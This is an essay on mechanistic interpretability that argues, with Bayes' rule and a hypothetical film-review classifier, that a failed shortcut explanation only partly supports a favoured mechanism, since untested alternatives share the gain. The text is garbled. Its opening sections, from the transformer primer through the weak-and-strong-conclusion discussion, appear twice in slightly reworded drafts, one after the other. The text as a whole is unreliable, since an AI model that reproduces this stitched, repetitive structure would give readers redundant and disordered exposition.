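# Failed shortcuts as evidence for mechanistic explanations of neural networks

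## Mechanistic explanations and the shortcuts they compete with

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. Anyone who has the weights can read them and run the network, but they come with no description of the method they carry out. Researchers propose such descriptions and test them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and check the hypotheses.

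Researchers often check a mechanistic explanation by comparing it with a simpler one. They propose an account of how a network produces some behaviour, then show that an explanation without the proposed mechanism cannot reproduce that behaviour. How strongly this failure supports their account depends on what other explanations there are, including those that nobody has tried.

### Inside a transformer

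Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises in sequence. An activation is the vector at a given token and layer. The network computes new activations for every input, using weights that stay fixed after training.

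Each layer adds its result to what is already there, and the running total at a token is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one travels through it. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If *a* and *m* stand for what those two parts add, then the residual stream after three layers is, leaving out some rescaling steps,

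h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the vector the token started with. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single part contributed to it, and can take that contribution out or put another in its place.

The MLP works on each token separately, while several attention heads, operating in parallel, move information between tokens. For each token, a head in this kind of language model computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, but never later ones. It then copies information from their residual streams into the current token's. In the phrase "not good", a head can carry information about "not" to the position of "good", but not the reverse. Any account of how such a model handles the phrase has to be consistent with that order.

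A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular task. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an uninformative value, and measuring what changes. Patching means replacing an activation with the one the same network computes on another input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the same place in the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer in that context.

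### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still run very different computations (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). An explanation of how a network works therefore has to do more than predict its outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer.

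Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the sum exceeds twelve. The network had learned a different method, based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The schoolbook procedure predicts every correct answer the network gives, but it is a false account of how the network computes those answers.

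A mechanistic explanation specifies which components take part and what information each one reads and writes, so it implies what should happen when somebody intervenes on them. But Barez and colleagues stress that the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than the claim to have identified the mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about chatbots that refuse harmful requests. Suppose overwriting the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses. The researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

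### A film-review classifier

Suppose a small transformer classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A researcher tests it on reviews that contain negated sentiment words, such as "not good" and "never dull", and finds that it classifies 90% of them correctly. This accuracy is the effect, meaning the measured behaviour that an explanation has to account for.

The researcher's favoured hypothesis is that a single attention head reverses the sentiment of negated words. At the position of a sentiment word, the head attends to any negation just before it. If there is one, the head adds a vector to the residual stream that flips the word's sentiment, so that "good" counts as bad and vice versa. Later layers then use the flipped sentiment.

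A sceptic replies that the network may only be counting words. A word count scores every positive word +1 and every negative word −1, and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. This is a shortcut, a simpler explanation of the same effect that needs neither word order nor a special head. It gives "The film is not good" a total of +1, which is the wrong verdict. It still gets some negated reviews right, because people who write "not good" often also write "dull" and "overlong", which lower the total. The researcher runs the count on the same reviews and it gets 55% of them right, which is hardly better than tossing a coin and 35 percentage points below the network. Word counting is now a defeated shortcut, one that somebody tested and that failed to reproduce the effect.

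The researcher never examined the possibility that the network stored a table of two-word phrases during training, with "not good" as negative and "not bad" as positive, much as it stores the sentiment of single words. Such a network would not reverse anything, but it would classify every phrase in the table the same way the reversing head would, so it could also reach 90%. The phrase table is an untested alternative, which means any explanation other than the favoured mechanism and the shortcuts already tried, including explanations nobody has thought of.

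Stored tables are a plausible solution because the transformer architecture can implement them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a collection of tables, some for pairs of adjacent tokens and some for triples whose first token may be further back. These tables predict the next token, though, and larger networks can do much more than look things up.

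Besides using a phrase table, a network might simply treat "not" as a negative word. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) reports a convolutional network, an older design that scans short stretches of text, that scored a two-word negation by combining the scores of the two words. When the first word was deleted from 65 phrases beginning with "not", "never" or "hardly", the score rose every time, even when the remaining words were negative, where reversal would have made it fall. The sceptic's counter failed partly because it left "not" off the list. In the invented example, a counter that gave "not" a score of −2 would get "not good" right, at −1, and "not bad" wrong, at −3. It might still do very well on a set of reviews in which most of the negated words are positive.

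### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The researcher can now draw a weak conclusion, that the network does more than count words, or a strong one, that the reversing head explains its behavior. The two are easy to confuse. If the word count was a fair one, the comparison of 55% with 90% is good, direct evidence for the weak conclusion, though the network may still count words and then correct the count for negations. How far does this evidence also support the strong conclusion?

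If a reversing head produces the effect, then the network is doing more than counting words. But evidence that it does more than count words doesn't establish that a reversing head is responsible, because the phrase table also goes beyond counting single words, and so do other mechanisms that nobody has described. I suspect the confusion comes from how such a comparison is set up.

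## Mechanistic explanations and the shortcuts they compete with

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical weights. Anyone with the weights can inspect them and run the network, but the weights come with no description of the method they carry out. Researchers propose such descriptions and test them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and checking the hypotheses.

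Researchers often test a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour by comparing it with a simpler explanation that needs none of the proposed mechanism. If the simpler explanation cannot reproduce the behaviour, that failure supports the mechanistic one. How strongly it does so depends on what other explanations there are, including those that nobody has tried.

### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and its layers revise that vector one after another. The vector at a given token and layer is called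 an activation. Activations are computed anew for every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Each layer adds its result to what is already there, and researchers call the running total at a token the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one travels through it. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If *a* and *m* stand for what those two parts add, then the residual stream after three layers is, leaving out some rescaling steps,

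h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the vector the token started with. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single part contributed to it, and can take that contribution out or put another in its place.

The MLP works on each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens through several heads that operate in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies information from their residual streams into the current token's. In language models of this kind, a head never uses later tokens, so in the phrase "not good" it can copy information about "not" to the position of "good", but not the reverse. Any explanation of how such a model handles the phrase has to be consistent with this restriction.

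A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an uninformative value, and measuring what changes. Patching means replacing an activation with the one the same network computes on another input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate patching with a model that continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer in that context.

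### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two networks can behave identically and still run very different computations. An explanation of how a network works therefore has to do more than predict its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer.

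Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the sum was too large. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The schoolbook method predicts every correct answer the network gives, but it is a false account of how the network computes them.

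A mechanistic explanation specifies which components take part and what information each one reads and writes. It also implies what should happen when someone intervenes on those components. However, Barez and colleagues stress that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about chatbots that refuse harmful requests. If overwriting the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

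### A film-review classifier

Suppose a small transformer classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A researcher collects reviews that contain negated sentiment words, such as "not good" and "never dull", and finds that the network classifies 90% of them correctly. This accuracy is the effect, meaning the measured behaviour that an explanation has to account for.

The researcher's favoured hypothesis is that a single attention head reverses the sentiment of negated words. At the position of a sentiment word, the head attends to any negation just before it. If there is one, the head adds a vector to the residual stream that reverses the word's sentiment, so that later layers treat "good" as bad and "bad" as good.

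A sceptic replies that the network may only be counting words. A word count scores each positive word +1 and each negative word −1, and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. Word counting is a shortcut, meaning a simpler explanation of the same effect, and it doesn't involve word order or a special head. It wrongly calls "The film is not good" favourable, because the total is +1. It still gets some negated reviews right, since people who write "not good" often also write "dull" and "overlong", which lower the total. The researcher runs the count on the same reviews and it gets 55% of them right, 35 percentage points below the network. Word counting is now a defeated shortcut, meaning one that was tested and failed to reproduce the effect.

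The network may instead have stored a table of two-word phrases during training, with "not good" entered as negative and "not bad" as positive, much as it stores the sentiment of single words. The researcher never examined this possibility. Such a network would classify every phrase in the table as the reversing head would, without reversing anything, so it too could reach 90%. The phrase table is an untested alternative, which means any explanation other than the favoured mechanism and the shortcuts already tried, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

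The transformer architecture clearly has room for solutions based on stored tables. Elhage and colleagues argued that a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a collection of tables, some for pairs of adjacent tokens and some for triples in which the first token may be further back. These tables are for predicting the next token, and larger networks can do much more than look things up.

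Another possibility is that "not" works as a negative word. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a convolutional network, which scans short stretches of text, scored two-word negations by combining the scores of the two words. When "not", "never" or "hardly" was deleted from the start of 65 phrases, the score rose every time, even where the remaining words were negative and reversal would have made it fall. In the invented example, the sceptic's counter failed partly because it left "not" off the list. A counter that gave "not" a score of −2 would get "not good" right, at −1, and "not bad" wrong, at −3. It might still do very well on a set of reviews in which most of the negated words are positive.

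### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The researcher can now draw a weak conclusion, that the network does more than apply the shortcut, or a strong one, that it uses the favoured mechanism. The two are easy to confuse. If the count was fair, the comparison of 55% with 90% is good, direct evidence for the weak conclusion, which still allows that the network counts words and then corrects the count for negations. How far does such evidence support the strong conclusion?

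If a reversing head produces the effect, then the model is doing more than counting words. The converse does not hold, because the phrase table also goes beyond counting single words, and so may other mechanisms that nobody has described. People probably assume it does because they consider only two explanations. If the reversing head and the word count were the only possible ones, the failure of the word count would prove that the reversing head produces the effect. Since there are others, the failure rules out only one rival, and how much more probable the reversing head becomes depends on how probable each explanation was beforehand.

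Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. If accuracy figures are the only evidence, the reversing head and the phrase table belong to the same class. An explanation is identifiable when the evidence fits it and no incompatible explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this requirement to any attempt to recover a network's true algorithm, so the evidence has to rule out every incompatible algorithm.

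Real networks show the same gap between the conclusions. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied recurrent networks, an older type that reads text one word at a time and updates a running state. On Yelp reviews, their best network reached 95.84% accuracy, against 93.57% for a model that only added up learned word scores. When they shuffled the words of each review, the network's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, close to the level of the word-score model. So the network was using word order, which is the weak conclusion. Finding out how it used word order took a separate investigation. They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the running state into a region where the network responded differently to the words that followed. Keeping the state out of that region disrupted the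 network's handling of context but not its basic adding up of sentiment.

Negation also explained only part of the gap. The network gave extra weight to words near the beginning and end of a review, and a word-score model with that adjustment alone reached 94.37% accuracy. This closes about a third of the gap without accounting for negation at all. The exact share is uncertain, because the same adjustment added only 0.23 points to a model that already allowed for words like "not" and "extremely".

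Some authors explicitly separate the two conclusions. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a direction in the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that tracks sentiment and flips when the context negates a word. The study leaves the circuitry that does the flipping to future work.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two possible mechanisms for that kind of task in two larger models. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model might promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it might construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly. Either mechanism would explain the model's behaviour better than a simple association between "amphibian" and "frog", so ruling out that association could not decide between them. Zhou and colleagues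 found signs of both. The outputs of middle attention layers promoted words related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of examples and suppressed words related to the original concept in more than 30%. These percentages are rough, because another language model did the labelling and one matching word in one layer was enough to count. But if the finding is right, a researcher who favoured suppression and tested it only against word association would have reported the less common mechanism as the whole explanation.

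Evidence from inside the network can leave the strong conclusion just as open to doubt. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) ablated the few heads in GPT-2 small that ranked highest for influence on negation. This made the model less sensitive to negation on their own test sentences, but slightly more sensitive on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. Ablating randomly chosen heads did almost nothing, which counts against the idea that any damage would have these effects. The researchers interpret the selected heads as a circuit for logical polarity whose effect varies with the kind of text. The heads clearly matter to the behaviour, but removing a component that simply registered negation should not improve the model's handling of negation.

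## How a shortcut's failure changes the probabilities

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. By this rule, a shortcut's failure makes the favoured mechanism more probable, but only up to a limit. That limit depends on how probable the untested alternatives were before the test.

### Bayes' rule with three hypotheses

Let S be the hypothesis that the shortcut alone produces the effect, M the hypothesis that the favoured mechanism produces it, and U the hypothesis that one of the untested alternatives does. Exactly one of the three is true, so their probabilities add up to 1. A network that counts words and then corrects the count with a reversing head falls under M, since counting alone would not produce the effect.

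Let F be the observation that the shortcut failed to reproduce the effect. P(M) is the prior probability of M, meaning its probability before the test. P(M | F) is its posterior probability, once the researcher knows that the shortcut failed. P(F | M) is a likelihood, meaning how probable the failure would be if M were true. Bayes' rule combines them like this:

P(M | F) = P(F | M) P(M) / [P(F | S) P(S) + P(F | M) P(M) + P(F | U) P(U)]

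The formula for U has the same denominator, so it disappears when one formula is divided by the other:

P(M | F) / P(U | F) = [P(F | M) / P(F | U)] × [P(M) / P(U)]

The fraction in the first brackets is a likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this equation the ratio form of Bayes' theorem and points out that the evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. If the shortcut's failure is equally probable under M and U, the ratio is 1 and the failure doesn't change the odds between them.

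M still gains, because S loses. Write r for P(F | S) / P(F | M), which is small when the shortcut would rarely fail if it were the true explanation. As long as M and U predict the failure equally well, Bayes' rule simplifies to

P(M | F) = P(M) / [1 − P(S) + r × P(S)]

In a perfect test, r is zero and the probability of M reaches its maximum, P(M) / (1 − P(S)). Since 1 − P(S) equals P(M) + P(U), this maximum is M's share of the probability that the shortcut did not have before the test. However decisively the shortcut fails, the probability it loses is split between M and U in proportion to their prior probabilities.

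Salmon (1990) discusses a parallel case from astronomy in *The Appraisal of Theories*. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This observation had a probability of zero in Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, and a probability of one in Copernicus's. But it also had a probability of one in Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. The phases of Venus therefore eliminated Ptolemy's system but gave no reason to prefer Copernicus's to Tycho's.

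### The film-review example in numbers

Suppose the researcher with the film-review classifier initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to word counting, 0.3 to the reversing head (M), and 0.2 to all untested alternatives together (U). If the network only counts words, the researcher's count should match it, so the probability of a failure is 0.05. Under either M or U, it is 0.9, a little below 1 because negated reviews often contain enough other clues for a word count to do well.

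| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of failure | Prior × probability | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, word counting | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| M, reversing head | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| U, anything else | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.475 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.475, gives the probabilities after a failure. The reversing head rises from 0.30 to 0.57, close to its maximum possible value of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60. The researcher now has good reason to reject word counting, and the reversing head is the leading explanation. But there is still a 38% chance that neither is responsible, and the odds between M and U are still three to two.

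A researcher who forgot about U would get a very different answer. With only S and M, in the same proportions, the probability of M, the reversing head, would start at 0.375 and rise to 0.92 after the shortcut failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a figure like this as an upper bound, since it is the probability of M if one of the listed hypotheses is true. Making every listed rival very improbable need not make M nearly certain, because a hypothesis that nobody has considered may fit the evidence better.

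The least reliable number in the table is probably the 0.9 for U. U is a catch-all hypothesis, and Salmon considers the likelihood of evidence under a catch-all "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting theories that nobody has yet conceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) similarly argues that adding "none of the above" completes a list of hypotheses without predicting anything definite. Salmon compares only the named theories with each other, so that the catch-all cancels out. The researcher can compare the reversing head with word counting this way, but can't work out how probable the reversing head is.

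Depending on the unknown number, M's final probability lies between 0.55, if U made the failure certain, and 0.92, if U made it impossible. I would put M's probability near the lower end, because any explanation in U must already account for the network's 90% accuracy by some means other than the sceptic's word count, so there is little reason to expect the count to match that accuracy. This holds even for explanations similar to the shortcut. If the network simply counted "not" as one more negative word, the plain count would still fall short, so its failure supports this slightly better counter as much as it supports the reversing head.

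The priors are rough too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they should reflect considerations such as simplicity and whether a hypothesis offers a reasonable causal mechanism, and a range often represents them better than a single number. A researcher might say only that the reversing head is between one and three times as probable as all the untested alternatives together. The limit for M then lies between 0.50 and 0.75, whatever the shortcut's prior. The size of U needs a separate argument. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) shows that a failed search for alternatives can be evidence that few exist, although it can also suggest that the problem is hard.

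### If the shortcut succeeds

If the word count had matched the network, the probability of word counting would have risen to 0.90 and that of the reversing head would have dropped to 0.06. The test may look biased against M, because the shortcut's success would nearly eliminate M, while its failure leaves M's probability not much above 0.5.

There is no bias. Before the test the researcher expects a failure with probability 0.475 and a success with probability 0.525. Weighting the two possible results for M accordingly gives

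0.475 × 0.568 + 0.525 × 0.057 = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30

which is the prior. This has to happen for any test and any set of numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives a short derivation and draws the consequence that nobody can design a test that will, on average, raise their confidence in a hypothesis. A researcher who counts the shortcut's failure in favour of M therefore has to count its success against M. Yudkowsky's example of somebody breaking this rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where a wicked life proved the accused guilty and so did a virtuous one, since witches pretend to be virtuous.

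The test can't separate M from U, because both predicted a failure. Only word counting predicted a success, so a success favors it alone, but after a failure M gets only part of the probability that word counting loses. A failure can still change M's probability more than a success does. In the example, a failure raises it by 27 percentage points and a success lowers it by 24. If word counting had started at 0.9, with M at 0.06 and U at 0.04, a failure would have raised M by 34 points, to 0.40, and a success would have lowered it by only 5.

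The researcher should expect M to average 0.30 without knowing which hypothesis is true, but the average changes if we assume that a particular one is. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* considers two equally probable rivals and notes that a hypothesis gains as much on average when it is true as it loses when its rival is true. With three hypotheses, a hypothesis can also gain on average when it is false. If the reversing head is real, a failure occurs nine times in ten, and M averages about 0.52 after the test. If the network only counts words, M averages about 0.08. If one of the untested alternatives is true, M again averages about 0.52, because a failure is just as probable as it would be if the head were real. A researcher who is wrong about the head, but right that the network does more than count words, should therefore expect this test to increase their confidence in the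 head.

### Changing the numbers

Suppose the sceptic had instead proposed an implausible shortcut, such as that the network judges reviews by their length, and everybody gave it a probability of 0.05. If M and U keep their odds of three to two, they start at 0.57 and 0.38. When the length rule fails, M rises from 0.57 to just under 0.60. The researcher has learned almost nothing, because almost everybody expected the failure. A success would have been surprising and would have lowered M to 0.40. Yudkowsky makes the general point that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction goes with a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

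These starting values are almost exactly the ones the researcher has after word counting fails once, so the same calculation shows that a second, independent failure of word counting would add about three percentage points. Five failed versions of much the same shortcut are very strong evidence against that shortcut, but most of the support for the favoured mechanism comes from the first failure.

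A shortcut can also fail because it was badly built. The researcher's count gives all positive words the same score, but a network that only counted words might well score "superb" higher than "fine", or include words missing from the researcher's list. The researcher's count could then do much worse than the network even though the network only counts words. Suppose this raises the probability of a failure under S from 0.05 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio between M and S falls from 18 to 2.25, and a failure now raises the probability of M only to 0.42. Word counting still has a probability of 0.31, so even the weak conclusion that the network does more than count words is no longer safe.

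The sceptic might respond to a failure by saying that the network does count words, only with a different list. Salmon describes the same move in the defence of Copernicus. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, and in Galileo's time nobody had seen them do so. Copernicans could answer that the stars were extremely far away. This assumption made the theory fit the observation, but people at the time could reasonably think that the theory and the assumption together were not very plausible, although the stars are in fact that far away.

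We can treat the sceptic's reply the same way. We can keep all word counters in S and accept that failure has a probability of 0.4 under S. Or we can restrict S to counters close to the one the researcher built, with a prior of about 0.29, and move the rest, with a prior of about 0.21, into U. M's posterior is 0.42 either way. The researcher can't give S the full 0.5 prior for all word counters and then treat the failure of one counter as if it had eliminated them all.

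M gains much more when the researcher eliminates a different alternative. Suppose the phrase table accounts for 0.12 of U's 0.2. The researcher compiles a table of two-word phrases from the training reviews, tries it on the negated reviews, and finds that it also falls far short of 90%. With both word counting and the phrase table gone, the limit for M becomes

0.3 / (1 − 0.5 − 0.12) = 0.3 / 0.38 ≈ 0.79

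With realistic tests, the probability of M ends up slightly lower than this. If the phrase table's failure has a probability of 0.05 under the phrase-table hypothesis and 0.9 under all the others, M rises from 0.57 to 0.72. This gain of 15 percentage points compares with 3 from a second failure of word counting, even though the phrase table had a much lower prior than word counting. The gain is larger because the first test had raised the phrase table's probability from 0.12 to 0.23.

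### When a network uses both

A successful word count lowers the probability to 0.06 for M, the hypothesis that a reversing head produces the effect. Counting alone accounts for the 90%, which removes the reason for believing M. But the network could still contain a reversing head. The head and the count might agree on most of the reviews in the test, or the head might matter only for kinds of review that the researcher didn't collect.

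The table can allow for this. Suppose that 0.1 of the 0.5 for word counting belongs to networks that have a reversing head even though counting is enough for the tested reviews, and that no network in U has one. The probability that the network has a reversing head is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 before the test, and falls to 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 after a success. It must fall if a failure would have raised it, but the head is far from refuted.

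Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, argue that scientific hypotheses often compete in this way without excluding each other. In their example, the extinction of the dinosaurs, an asteroid impact and massive volcanic eruptions could both have happened. But if the impact explains the evidence by itself, the evidence no longer gives much reason to think the eruptions caused the extinction. Some geologists argued against volcanism on roughly these grounds. Others replied that the evidence was much more probable given both events than given the impact alone, in which case the two hypotheses may not compete at all.

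The hypotheses in any calculation with S, M and U must be worded so that they exclude each other, which is easy to get wrong. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, notes that a hypothesis naming one cause can compete with a hypothesis naming that cause and another, although the second appears to entail the first. For example, "the network counts words" is compatible with a reversing head until it is reworded as "the network only counts words". Schupbach and Glass object to this sort of rewording because the hypotheses scientists have in mind are usually compatible.

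Schupbach and Glass also simulated the errors that can result from wrongly assuming that two hypotheses are mutually exclusive. In each run, they built a probability model in which both hypotheses could be true, altered it so that only one could be, and checked whether the altered model still chose the more probable hypothesis. It did so more than 97% of the time when the hypotheses were in strong direct conflict. They then counted every hypothesis that was more likely true than false, including cases where both were. When the conflict was only moderate, the altered model found fewer than 75% of these hypotheses, largely because it could never choose more than one.

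Interpretability researchers can make the same assumption, that one mechanism performs the task, without noticing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods for finding a circuit average each component's importance over all the examples of a task and return a single circuit. If a network counted words in long reviews and relied on a reversing head in short ones, these methods could not show that it used two mechanisms.

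### When the mechanism predicts the failure more exactly

The limit of 0.60 holds only as long as M and U predict the evidence equally well. Nearly any explanation that goes beyond word counting predicts that the word count will fall short. The reversing head has a more specific consequence, which is that the count and the network should disagree on the reviews where flipping the negated words would change the sign of the total, and agree on almost all the others.

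Suppose the researcher writes this prediction down before the test and then finds exactly that pattern. Suppose also that the pattern has a probability of 0.6 under M and 0.02 under word counting. The phrase table, which has a probability of 0.12, predicts the same pattern as the reversing head, so the pattern has a probability of 0.6 under it too. The remaining 0.08 of U covers mechanisms that mostly lead to other patterns. For instance, a counter that scored "not" as −2 would classify "not bad" as unfavourable, as the plain count does, but the reversing head would not. We assume the pattern has an average probability of 0.1 under these mechanisms.

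The reversing head then has a probability of 0.67, above the old limit. Its odds relative to U as a whole have improved from 1.5 to 2.25, so in this case the failure has favoured the head over the untested alternatives. This requires the researcher to have made the prediction in advance, because an account of the head that could be adjusted to fit any pattern of errors would not have given this pattern a probability as high as 0.6.

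The whole increase in probability came from the alternatives that predicted a different result. The odds between the reversing head and the phrase table stayed at 2.5 to 1. To change them, the researcher needs an observation for which those two explanations predict different results, such as what the network does with a negated phrase that never occurred in its training reviews.

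## Alternatives that nobody has tested

The calculations for the film-review classifier assumed a probability of 0.2 for the untested alternatives, U, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the reversing-head explanation starts at a probability of 0.3, a shortcut's failure can raise it to at most 0.86 when U is 0.05, but to at most 0.33 when U is 0.6. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much probability to assign to explanations that nobody has listed.

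### The best of a bad lot

Inference to the best explanation is the rule of accepting whichever available hypothesis explains the evidence best. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the available hypotheses may all be false, in which case the winner is only the best of a bad lot. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The rule compares only hypotheses that somebody has formulated.
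2. From the comparison, a reasoner learns which of them explains the evidence best, but not whether any of them is true.
3. So the winner is probably true only if the true explanation is probably on the list.
4. To assume that it is on the list, without further argument, is to assume that people have some built-in tendency to think of the right explanation.
5. There is no good reason to believe in such a tendency, since people hardly ever consider all the possible explanations.

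Therefore, the fact that a hypothesis is the best available explanation does not by itself make it probable.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. A person hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and finds that some cheese is missing. They consider an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. Because they haven't thought of a mouse, even the best of these explanations, the prank, is very improbable.

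Dellsén also describes a pattern of reasoning much like the argument from failed shortcuts. Someone proposes several hypotheses and, after all but the last are refuted, concludes that the last one is true. This is a bad inference. If anything, the refutations suggest that the person tends to guess wrong. That concern applies less to an interpretability researcher who proposed the shortcuts expecting them to fail, but such a researcher can't then present the failures as the outcome of a serious search for the truth.

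### Replies from Lipton, Schupbach and Davey

Peter Lipton, a leading defender of the rule, suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so the list can't be a bad lot. Dellsén replies that the hypothesis can be trivially the better explanation. For example, a break-in explains a broken lock and missing valuables, whereas "there was no break-in" explains nothing. In the classifier example, "a reversing head produces the effect" and "a phrase table produces the effect" each explain the 90% accuracy better than their own negations do, but they can't both be true.

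Lipton's other reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists can rank the theories they have. Lipton argued that they could not do this reliably unless their background theories were roughly true. Since those theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, he concluded that scientists must also be fairly good at proposing true theories. Dellsén objects that "reliable" could mean that the rankings match the available evidence or that they match how close the theories are to the truth. He argues that the first doesn't require true background theories, since evidence can mislead, and that nobody should grant the second. For example, when Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, the available evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, and it shifted in his favour only in the 1950s or 1960s.

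Some of the background knowledge in interpretability is certainly true because engineers designed the architecture. They know, for example, that attention in these models never uses later tokens. This knowledge helps researchers work out what a network can compute, but it helps much less in guessing which of those computations training has produced.

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the bad lot objection, if it worked, would count against every form of inference. Even inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A" can lead to a false conclusion when a premise is false, and nobody blames the rule. Schupbach says the same of a list of false hypotheses: the fault is in the list, not the rule. Dellsén replies that the person with the missing cheese has no false premises. There was scratching, and the prank is the best explanation considered. The inference still leads to an improbable conclusion,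 which cannot happen with "if A then B" when the premises are true. Schupbach could choose to judge the rule only by cases in which the list contains the truth, but by that standard the refute-all-but-the-last pattern would also count as good reasoning.

Whether or not Schupbach is right about the rule, the film-review researcher still has to show that the list includes what the network really does.

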